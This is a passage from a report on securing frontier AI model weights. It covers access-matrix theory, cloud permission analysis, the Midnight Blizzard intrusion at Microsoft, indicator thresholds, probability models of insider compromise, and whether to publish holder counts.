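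Their model is a table with a row for each subject (a user or a program) and a column for each object (a file, for example, or another subject). Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. The system also has a fixed set of commands. A command checks whether certain rights are in certain cells and, if they are, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, a sharing command could check that Sam owns a file and then enter "read" in Joe's cell for that file.

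The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from today's table, can put a particular right into a cell that did not have it before. For model weights, this means whether anyone new could ever get the right to read them. Even a momentary right counts, because if one command grants Joe permission to read and then deletes it, Joe has had time to copy the file. Similarly, someone who can approve their own four-hour grant has effective access between grants.

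Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question correctly for every system. Their proof relies on the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. The proof turns any Turing machine into a set of permissions:

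1. Each subject stands for one cell of the tape, and owning the next subject puts the cells in order.
2. The rights that a subject has over itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is currently reading that cell, the state the machine is in.
3. Each command carries out one step of the machine. If the machine needs more tape, the command creates a new subject.
4. The right that stands for the final state can appear in the table only if the machine reaches that state.

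An algorithm that could always predict whether this right would appear could also always predict whether the machine would reach its final state, and no algorithm can do that. Harrison and colleagues add that a single fixed system can be complicated enough that no general method can answer the question.

The result does not rule out answers for particular systems, and the same paper proves that a program can always decide whether a right can leak if every command performs only one operation. Harrison and colleagues admit that such systems are not very realistic, because even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found and corrected a mistake in the 1976 paper's proof of how hard this restricted problem is. The question is also decidable for systems that cannot create anything new,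 but the calculation can take impractically long.

Other restrictions help much more. *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, notes that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in 1976 where the time needed grows only in proportion to the system's size. The backward search over an access graph has the same property because following one link never closes another, so the program does not have to try links in different orders. The program also does not need to consider new accounts, because an account that an administrator creates can do only what she could already arrange to do herself.

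The simplification produces some false alarms. If a rule bars anyone who manages the access logs from reading the weights, a basic graph may still show a path that only a person with both roles could use. For a count of effective access, false alarms are usually better than missed paths, as long as someone checks the paths before removing permissions.

Harrison and colleagues also noted that the safety question is trivial if it includes owners, since an owner can give a file to anyone. They suggested deleting trusted subjects from the table before asking it. A count of effective access likewise assumes that the people on the read list will not give a copy to someone else.

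Their commands can express a two-person rule by checking that one subject has the right to request and another has the right to approve. But a command cannot check that the two subjects are different, so someone with both rights could satisfy the rule alone. Real approval systems have the same flaw when they let engineers approve their own changes.

### Automated reasoning over cloud permissions

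Inside a cloud account, it can be hard to establish even whether a particular role can read a particular file. One policy may allow an engineer's role to read all storage, another on the storage itself may allow only certain roles, and a third may forbid access from outside the company's network. Since a denial normally overrides a grant, the rules have to be evaluated together to determine who has access.

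Amazon's Zelkova translates an access policy into a logical formula. Suppose a company wants to know whether anyone outside the training group can read the weight files. Zelkova gives a solver two conditions, "the policy allows this request" and "the requester is outside the training group", and the solver searches for a request that meets both. If one exists, the solver returns it as an example. If the solver proves that none exists, the proof covers every possible request, including those no tester would think of. Amazon's engineers have described running a billion such queries a day.

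Zelkova's formulas describe individual policies. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), built on Zelkova to analyse several types of policy together. In June 2025, AWS (2025) announced a tool that uses automated reasoning to report every user and role in a customer's organisation that can reach the resources the customer selects. It checks those resources daily. For weights stored with AWS, the tool is a good source of "can read" links.

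The tool can list a role without identifying the people who can use it, however, and it covers only what happens inside AWS. At the invented company, it could find at most 46 of the 78 people: the 40 on the read list and the six cloud administrators who are not on it. It would list the role that the deployment code uses, but not the 25 engineers who can change the code. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* also notes that the tool does not report access by AWS's own services or internal service accounts. When the tool cannot fully determine whether outsiders have access, it reports a possible problem to avoid missing one.

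Recent research suggests that "can change" links are common. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined 789 real serverless applications, which are programs that a cloud provider starts on demand without the customer managing a server. It compared the permissions developers had granted with those each application needed, and found excess permissions in 47.7% of the applications. Of all the applications, 18.8%, or about 148, had unneeded permissions that would let them gain further ones. The 18.8% is more worrying for an access graph because these permissions create new paths and don't just widen existing ones. The study did not look at AI developers, so it doesn't estimate how many such links surround model weights.

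The date of the search also matters. *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities* (Parisel, 2026) tracks how the permissions of service accounts and similar identities changed in one large organisation's Microsoft Azure environment. Some identities repeatedly returned to the same permission states, and the paper reports persistent patterns of escalation that a single snapshot cannot show. If a maintenance account can change the read list every Sunday but loses that power on Monday, a search every Wednesday would always miss this access. A team can avoid this by combining all the links that existed at any time during the month, but the result will include some paths whose links never existed at the same time.

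*Permissions on the Loose* and the AWS tools concern what policies allow. *Evaluating Behavioral Context for Interpretable IAM Policy Risk Scoring in Cloud Environments* (2026) criticises earlier analysis methods for looking at policies in isolation and ignoring how people and programs behave when they use them. The criticism is fair for deciding which of 78 people to look at first, since an account that suddenly starts using an old permission deserves attention. It is less relevant to the count itself, because a thief can use a permission that its owner has never used.

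*Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach* (2025) observed that the literature covered AWS's tools well but gave Azure little dedicated treatment. A developer that keeps weights with several cloud providers may therefore understand who has access much better on one than on another.

### How an old test account led into Microsoft

An intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in January 2024 shows how much effective access can differ from access on paper. According to Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024), hackers working for Russia's foreign intelligence service guessed the password of an old test account that did not require a second proof of identity at login. They then took control of an old test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems, and used that application to open employees' mailboxes.

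The intrusion began in late November 2023, and Microsoft detected it on 12 January 2024. In its first statement, Microsoft (2024) said the hackers had read a very small percentage of corporate email accounts, including those of senior leaders and of staff in cybersecurity and legal roles. It said it had found no evidence that they had reached source code, production systems or AI systems.

By March, the hackers had reached some of Microsoft's source code repositories and internal systems, and were using information from the stolen emails to gain, or try to gain, more access, according to a Microsoft update reproduced by Dissent (2024), *Update on Microsoft Actions Following Attack by Nation State Actor Midnight Blizzard*. Microsoft had still found no evidence that they had compromised the systems it hosts for customers. Fortune's *Microsoft admits Russian state hack still not contained* (2024)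 reported that the company was still trying to evict them.

Laid out as a graph, the path has four links, and a search of the permission records could have found only some of them:

| Link | Would a search of permissions find it? |
|---|---|
| From the hackers to the test account | No, because they guessed the password |
| From the test account to the test application | Probably, if the records covered the test environment |
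| From the test application to corporate mailboxes | Yes, because the application had elevated access |
| From the mailboxes to source code and internal systems | No, because it ran through secrets in the emails |

The test application's link to corporate systems was the one to cut, because it was left over from earlier work and connected a poorly protected environment to an important one. Microsoft said that its current rules would have required the same team to turn on stronger login protection for the test environment. It advised other organisations to check the privileges of all their identities, especially those that are unknown, no longer in use or unsuited to their purpose.

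Microsoft has since removed many possible starting points for attacks. By April 2025 it had deleted 6.3 million tenants, which are separate customer or test areas in its cloud. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that the company has shut down 1.4 million unused applications. The report attributes the most serious security failures to "composite attack paths", in which several modest weaknesses combine, and recommends addressing these before isolated faults.

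Microsoft now also has a system of several AI agents that examines a cloud service's code, identity settings, network and running state together to find such combinations. Its security engineers confirmed more than 90% of the findings, so the system raises few false alarms, but this figure does not measure how many paths it misses. Microsoft also does not say how many unused applications or risky paths remain, and these figures are its own assessment of its defences.

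An AI developer probably has old test accounts, because teams set up temporary environments for experiments and move on quickly. The backward search would find any that have a path to the weights, as long as the developer collects data from test environments too.

### What the access graph leaves out

The graph contains only the links that someone has recorded, so it can miss access through shared secrets, the gap used by the hackers who breached Microsoft. If an engineer pastes the backup account's key into a chat channel with 200 members, up to 200 more people can read the weights, and no permission list changes. Software can search messages, documents and code for text that looks like a key. The team can then add a "can act as" link to the backup account from everyone who could read the message, and remove those links once the company has replaced the key.

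Unrecorded weight copies are worse, because the search starts from the recorded copies. It will miss everyone who can reach the weights only through a server missing from the inventory, however many there are.

Software flaws can give an attacker powers that no administrator granted. Some attack graphs include known flaws as links, for example from anyone on the office network to a host that lacks a security update. Heat-ray left flaws out to keep its data manageable. A developer could add known flaws for the hosts closest to its weights, where the list is short, but the graph would still miss undiscovered flaws.

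Physical access appears in different records. A company can use the badge list for its own server room to link people to the hosts inside, although the list may omit the locksmith and the cleaners' agency. It has no such list for a cloud provider's building.

Persuasion is the hardest of these to include. Any employee might talk a colleague into running a command or approving a change, so a graph that included persuasion would link everyone to everyone, and the search would return the whole company. Leaving it out keeps the count usable but makes a two-person rule look stronger on the graph than it is.

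## Setting thresholds and reading the count

To use the number of people who can reach a model's weights as an indicator, a company has to decide how to calculate it, who is responsible for it and which values call for action. Without those decisions, a manager who sees that a search of the access graph found 78 people can't tell whether that is too many or who should act if the count rises to 90.

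### Defining the indicator

Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri (2024), in *Measurement Guide for Information Security, Volume 1*, list the details an organisation should record for every security measure it uses. The guide comes from NIST and covers security in general. An invented company might fill in the main fields like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Let people copy the weights only if their work requires it |
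| Scope | All weight copies in the inventory, including backups and copies in memory. Covers employees and contractors, but not cloud providers' staff |
| Measure | Number of people who can copy the weights without anyone else's approval |
| Formula | Count each person once if they can copy the weights or can give themselves that power |
| Target | 20 or fewer |
| Data sources | Permission lists, login lists for hosts, and the access graph |
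| Frequency | Collect every week, report every month |
| Information owner | Head of infrastructure |
| Information collector | Analyst in the security team |
| Information customer | Chief information security officer |

Schroeder and colleagues advise separating the collector from the owner where possible, to avoid a conflict of interest. At this company, the infrastructure team grants the access and a high count reflects badly on it, so someone else should do the counting. Small companies may not have enough staff to separate the roles. Schroeder and colleagues also suggest collecting data as often as the thing being measured changes, though the reporting interval can suit the people who read the results.

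Someone also needs the authority to act on the count. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that each risk have a named senior manager as its owner, and that the executive who advises on risk and challenges decisions not own any risks. Published AI safety frameworks are often vague about this. Carlucci and colleagues found that public documents did not identify a person or role responsible for four important tasks, including pausing or restricting a deployment. They found a role that could widen a deployment but none that could narrow it. A company with the same gap in its access rules would have people who can approve new holders but nobody clearly responsible for removing them.

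### A specimen panel

Schroeder and colleagues warn against adopting every available number and advise that, at first, "less is often more". Six numbers are enough to cover the main ways access to weights can grow. The values and levels below are invented.

| Indicator | This month | Warning | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who can copy the weights alone | 18 | Over 20 | Over 30 |
| Effective holders (people with any access path to the weights) | 64 | Over 60 | Over 80 |
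| Standing share (people with standing access, out of everyone with standing access or eligible to request it) | 9 of 45, or 20% | Over 10% | Over 25% |
| Service accounts without an owner | 1 | 1 | 3, or any for over 30 days |
| Hosts with decrypted weights | 780, all on the company's list | 1 host not on the list | Any still unexplained after a day |
| Unused entitlements | 66 of 300, or 22% | Over 15% | Over 30% |

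Four of the six indicators have reached their warning levels, but the number of people who can copy the weights has not. A manager who watched only that number would miss the four warnings.

The company should report percentages alongside the counts behind them. Suppose it removes 15 of the 36 eligible holders because they no longer need access. The standing share rises from 9 of 45 (20%) to 9 of 30 (30%) and crosses the escalation level, even though fewer people hold access. The company should cancel the alarm but keep working to reduce standing access among the nine people who have it.

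The levels matter only if they trigger something:

| Level | Who acts | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Information owner | Explain the change within five working days and propose access to remove |
| Escalation | Chief information security officer and risk owner | Stop all new grants of that kind, and tell senior management within a day |
| Escalation for over 30 days | Board's risk committee | Decide whether to pause the work that needs the access |

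The last step follows Campos and colleagues, who say a developer must pause development if it cannot reach the level of protection it has set itself.

The company should find out what caused a rise before acting on it. Suppose the number of people who can copy the weights goes from 18 last month to 26 this month. The company granted access to three people and removed it from one, and a search for unrecorded copies found an old backup that six more people could copy. The warning is justified because all 26 can copy the weights, but six of them could already do so last month, so the company should correct last month's figure to 24. If managers treat every increase as a failure, staff will have a reason not to search for forgotten copies. NIST's *Measurement Guide for Information Security, Volume 2* (2024) likewise asks organisations to identify the causes of a poor result before choosing a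 remedy, and then to rank remedies by cost and impact.

### Where the levels could come from

There is no accepted threshold to copy. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that engineers in mature fields can sometimes look up a threshold in a technical standard that lawmakers have approved, but that this isn't possible for general-purpose AI. Choosing a threshold also takes moral judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and the paper argues that a company's safety team or management should not make that judgement alone.

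The company's target of 20 comes from RAND's third security level. RAND's experts broadly agreed on the two lowest levels and disagreed more at each level above. RAND also reports more agreement on which measures to include than on which matter most. The limit of 20 is therefore an informed judgement, and nobody has tested whether a company where 20 people can copy the weights is much safer than one where 30 can.

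A company can also base the warning level on its own needs. It lists the tasks that require someone to copy the weights, works out how many people each task takes, allows for absences and sets the level slightly above the total. This is probably the best place to start, because it makes managers justify each person's access. But a company that needs 80 people who can copy the weights may still be running too much risk.

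Past values are the easiest source for a threshold and can be the most misleading. Schroeder and colleagues describe setting an acceptable range from the average and the standard deviation, which measures how widely values spread around the average. Suppose a company raises an alarm when the count exceeds the average of the previous 12 months by more than two standard deviations. If the count has grown by one person every month, that average is 6.5 below the current count and two standard deviations are about 7.2, so the threshold stays about 0.7 above the count and the alarm never goes off. Growth of ten people a month wouldn't trigger it either, because the standard deviation grows in proportion. A threshold based on a rolling average can catch a sudden jump, but detecting entitlement creep requires a fixed limit.

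The most principled way to set a threshold is to start from a risk tolerance, the amount of risk a company or society has decided to accept. Campos and colleagues cite aviation, where the American regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. They propose that an AI developer set a tolerance, then pair each key risk indicator with a key control indicator. If a model crosses a threshold for dangerous capability, its protections must reach a matching threshold. In their hypothetical example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, would need RAND's third security level to keep the risk of causing $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. A limit on the number of holders would be part of such a security level, and it could fall as models become more dangerous.

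Campos and colleagues acknowledge that current methods struggle to connect capabilities to risk in numbers, and later work describes the same gap. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) says that no authoritative, universally accepted thresholds exist for severe risks from frontier AI. It recommends combining capability tests with analysis of threats and likely impact. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers mostly use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk instead of expressing risk as a likelihood and a severity.

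Even capability indicators often lack thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises one developer for naming the biology tests it would run without saying what score would be worrying. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) judges capability tests by whether they are unsaturated (models have not yet reached the top of the scale), validated by the research community and relevant to the risk. A count of standing holders is relevant to the risk of theft, but it can saturate at zero and stay there even if the list of eligible holders doubles. Nobody has validated it against real thefts, because there are almost none to compare it with.

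### What a count implies

To turn a risk tolerance into a limit on the number of holders, a company must estimate how much risk each holder adds. Suppose an attacker has a 0.5% chance per year of compromising each holder, by taking over their account or recruiting them, and that these chances are independent. The probability that all *n* holders get through the year safely is 0.995ⁿ, so the probability of at least one compromise is 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

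If a thief needs two holders, the company can also subtract the chance that exactly one falls, which is *n* × 0.005 × 0.995ⁿ⁻¹.

| Holders | Chance of at least one compromise in a year | Chance of at least two | Expected number of compromised holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5% | 0.4% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 39% | 9% | 0.5 |
| 500 | 92% | 71% | 2.5 |

On these assumptions, requiring two people for access at a company with 100 holders cuts the risk about as much as removing 80 of the holders. The requirement does much less at a company with 500 holders, where at least two are likely to be compromised in a year.

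The table overstates the risk under a two-person rule because it counts a compromise in January and another in November as a pair. If each compromise lasts a month before the company discovers it, two in the same year overlap only about 16% of the time. With 100 holders, the chance of an overlapping pair during the year is then about 2%, down from 9% in the table, so quick detection makes a two-person rule much stronger.

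The chance of at least one compromise is also a poor measure of progress at a large company. Removing ten of 20 holders lowers it from 9.5% to 4.9%, while removing ten of 500 lowers it only from 91.8% to 91.4%. Yet the expected number of compromised holders falls by 0.05 in both cases. A company with hundreds of holders should track the expected number, or it may conclude that modest cuts are pointless.

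### How far to trust the calculation

The 0.5% is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. With 100 holders, a yearly chance of 0.1% each gives a 10% chance of at least one compromise, and 2% each gives 87%. Suppose a company decides to accept a 5% yearly chance that any holder is compromised. The number of holders it can allow depends on the figure it assumes:

| Assumed yearly chance per holder | Most holders the company can allow |
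|---|---|
| 0.1% | 51 |
| 0.5% | 10 |
| 2% | 2 |

Real data do little to narrow this range. RAND cites a survey by the security company Barracuda, in which one in five organisations had accounts compromised through spearphishing (fake messages tailored to the recipient) in 2021. That would imply a chance of about 0.2% per person if each organisation had 100 people, or about 0.02% if each had 1,000. Few of them would have faced attackers as determined as those who want a frontier model. Nevo's claim that a leak is more likely than not with 50 trusted employees implies a higher chance, at least 1.4% per employee if they act independently.

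Holders also differ in how likely they are to be compromised. Suppose 90 of the 100 have a 0.2% chance each and the other ten have 3.2%, which keeps the average at 0.5%. The chance of at least one compromise is still about 40%. Removing the ten riskiest people lowers it to 16%, while removing ten of the others lowers it only to 38%, even though the count drops to 90 in both cases. The riskiest holders may not be the ones managers expect. Experts told RAND that some people in operations, legal or compliance work have emergency access that bypasses most defences, and RAND notes that some of these departments are less technically skilled and easier to attack.

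Compromises are not independent either, because one weakness can expose many people. RAND describes how the spyware company NSO Group had a method that for years let its customers infect any iPhone without the owner's knowledge. Suppose there is a 1% yearly chance of an attack that takes over every holder at once, on top of each holder's individual 0.5%. For a two-person rule with 20 holders, the risk more than triples, from 0.4% to 1.4%. Cutting the group to ten lowers it only to 1.1%, and no further cut can bring it below 1%. Giving approvers a different kind of device would help more.

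The calculation also assumes that having fewer holders doesn't make each one more likely to be attacked. If a company cuts its holders from 100 to ten, attackers may concentrate on those ten. If each person's yearly chance of being compromised rose from 0.5% to 3% as a result, the chance of at least one compromise in a year would be 26%. That is lower than the 39% for 100 holders, but well above the 4.9% that the formula gives for ten holders if the individual chance stays at 0.5%.

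Finally, an attacker who compromises a holder's account still has to find the weights, copy them and get them out before anyone stops the transfer. If one compromise in ten leads to a theft, the yearly chance of theft with 100 holders is about 5%, not 39%. A company can get some evidence about that fraction by trying to steal its own weights, and RAND's fourth level includes both automated and manual attempts to do so.

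The formula is useful for comparing arrangements at one company, such as having fewer holders or adopting a two-person rule. It cannot show that a company with 20 holders faces a 9.5% risk.

### How the number can fall while the risk stays

Suppose an invented company reports that it has cut its holders from 60 to 25 in a quarter. It made three changes:

| Change | Effect on the reported number | What happened in practice |
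|---|---|---|
| 12 people began to share one login | −11 | All 12 can still read the weights |
| 9 people moved to a "platform support" role that the count leaves out | −9 | They kept the same permissions |
| 15 people moved to the eligible list, with automatic approval | −15 | Each can still get in alone, by asking first |

The first two changes don't make the company safer, and the third only reduces the hours of access. All 60 people can still reach the weights without a colleague's approval.

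A company should not tie bonuses to the count, because pressure to lower it can encourage people to share logins, even if no manager intends to deceive anyone. This is especially likely if the company freezes new access grants while people still have work to do. Sharing logins is already common, and RAND cites a survey in which 62% of employees shared passwords by text message or email. Campos and colleagues also warn that when each layer of management has an incentive to report good news, senior executives may receive only a small fraction of what they need to know.

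The easiest check is to compare the logs of actual access with the roster, the list of people who are supposed to have it. The security team takes every account that opened, copied or loaded weights during the month and traces each login to a laptop and its user. At the invented company, the logs might show 31 people, of whom 19 are among the 25 on the roster. The other 12 need an explanation the same day, since they reached the weights by a route the count missed. The six people on the roster who never appear in the logs may not need their access. Tracing logins to laptops also exposes the shared account, because several machines use it.

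This comparison depends on unaltered logs. It will miss administrators who could read the weights but haven't, and anyone who reads a host's memory without leaving a record.

Sampling can find some of the people the logs miss. The team picks employees who are not on the roster and tests whether their accounts can open a dummy file with the same permissions as the weights. Suppose 5% of off-roster staff at a large company have access that nobody recorded. A random sample of 30 has a 79% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% have it, the chance is 26%, and the team would need to test about 300 people to have a 95% chance of finding one. A small sample that finds nobody is therefore weak evidence that the roster is complete.

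Schroeder and colleagues describe two alternatives to random sampling. Stratified sampling divides staff into groups and samples within each. The team could use it to test more people in operations and IT support, where unrecorded access is more likely. They caution that this can bias the results, so the team should not treat the rate it finds there as the rate for the whole company. Systematic sampling takes readings at regular intervals, such as the first Monday of each month, and can miss an underlying pattern. A manager who knows the date can also take people off the roster on Friday and restore them on Tuesday, so the team should count the roster on unannounced dates.

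An outside audit is the strongest of these checks, because everyone inside the company may have a reason to favor the reported count. Campos and colleagues say that external auditors must confirm a security level before anyone treats it as valid, and that risk management without independent checks can become "purely performative". The auditor should choose the date, recalculate the count from the raw permission lists, and see the names of everyone who has left the list since the previous audit and where they went. The company has to keep those records, or it will be unable to support its count, just as the NSA could not document the numbers behind its claimed reductions.

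### What very few holders cost

A company can depend too much on the few people who still have access. To have two people available at every hour to approve and carry out emergency work on the weights, it must fill two posts for 168 hours a week. That takes 8.4 people working 40 hours each, or ten if holidays and illness take up 15% of their time. At the same rate of absence, a company with only three holders and a two-person rule would lack a pair on about 15 working days a year, even if it needed one only during office hours. If two of the three resigned, nobody could act until the company granted access to a replacement.

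Software can handle routine restarts, but some work will still need people. A target of three or four holders is therefore unrealistic unless a restricted interface already handles nearly all other work.

A company with fewer holders can also give each one closer attention. At RAND's fifth level, the company actively protects executives and people who handle sensitive material. This protection is expensive, intrudes on the people who receive it, and is far easier to provide for ten people than for 100.

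Cutting the number of people with access may slow research, and it could slow safety research more than other work. If 60 people at a company want 20 places, the teams with product deadlines are likely to press hardest, and the count would be the same if they got all 20. The company can reserve some places for people who study the model's dangers, or report the count by team. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures in its top two levels that would hurt productivity, collaboration and culture, and their estimates of the cost varied widely, so nobody can say in general how much research a cut would delay.

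Reducing the number of holders can also weaken oversight of those who remain. With 100 holders, somebody may notice that a colleague has copied a file to the wrong place or changed a model without recording it. With six who approve one another's requests every week, a dishonest holder has fewer people to get past, and friends are less likely to ask questions. Campos and colleagues stress that people several levels below senior management are often the ones who observe risks and need safe ways to report them.

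People who cannot copy the weights can still oversee those who can, by reviewing logs, testing the model's behaviour or approving copies. A company that cuts its holders from 100 to 20 could ask some of the other 80 to do this work. They would add little risk of theft as long as they could not also change permissions. If the company cuts holders without finding any reviewers, it lowers the chance of theft by an outsider but makes it easier for a remaining insider to hide a theft.

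A large developer with hundreds of holders has a good case for cutting the number substantially, because the last few hundred probably add risk without being essential. The case for going from 20 to ten is much less clear. Under the 0.5% formula, that cut lowers the estimated risk by less than five percentage points, before allowing for attackers who concentrate on fewer people, and ten is the minimum needed to keep two people on duty around the clock.

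### Whether to publish the number

At present, a developer can increase its number of holders of privileged access tenfold without anyone outside noticing. If developers published the count, outsiders such as customers, regulators and researchers could check whether it was growing and challenge a promise of "strong access controls". A developer with 500 holders would also face pressure if its competitors had 50.

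Security practice tends towards secrecy. NIST advises organisations to protect the data from their security measurements as strictly as the system itself, and under RAND's fourth level the company designates details of its weight security as sensitive. These rules make sense for most of the panel, because an attacker would benefit from knowing that one service account has no owner, that four hosts are missing from the inventory, or which office most holders work in. The names and access paths are even more sensitive.

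The total identifies nobody, so it is much less useful to an attacker. A very small number might help a little, since an attacker who learns that only four people can copy the weights knows to look for those four. A sudden jump could also reveal that a company is in disarray. Publishing a range, such as 21 to 50, after a three-month delay would remove most of this risk but hide small changes.

The more serious objection is that publishing the count gives a company a stronger reason to manipulate it. If newspapers rank developers by their counts, those that include contractors and cloud administrators will look worse than those that leave them out. Publishing the count without defining who is included could therefore do more harm than good.

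A reasonable compromise is for the company to publish three figures every quarter, as ranges: the number of people who can copy the weights without anyone else's help, the number of effective holders, and the number of eligible holders. It would also publish its definitions, any changes to them, and the name of the outside auditor who recalculated the figures. Regulators could receive the exact numbers and the full panel in confidence. If the company changed a definition, it would report the figures under both the old and new definitions for a year, so that nobody could mistake a change in wording for a reduction in access.
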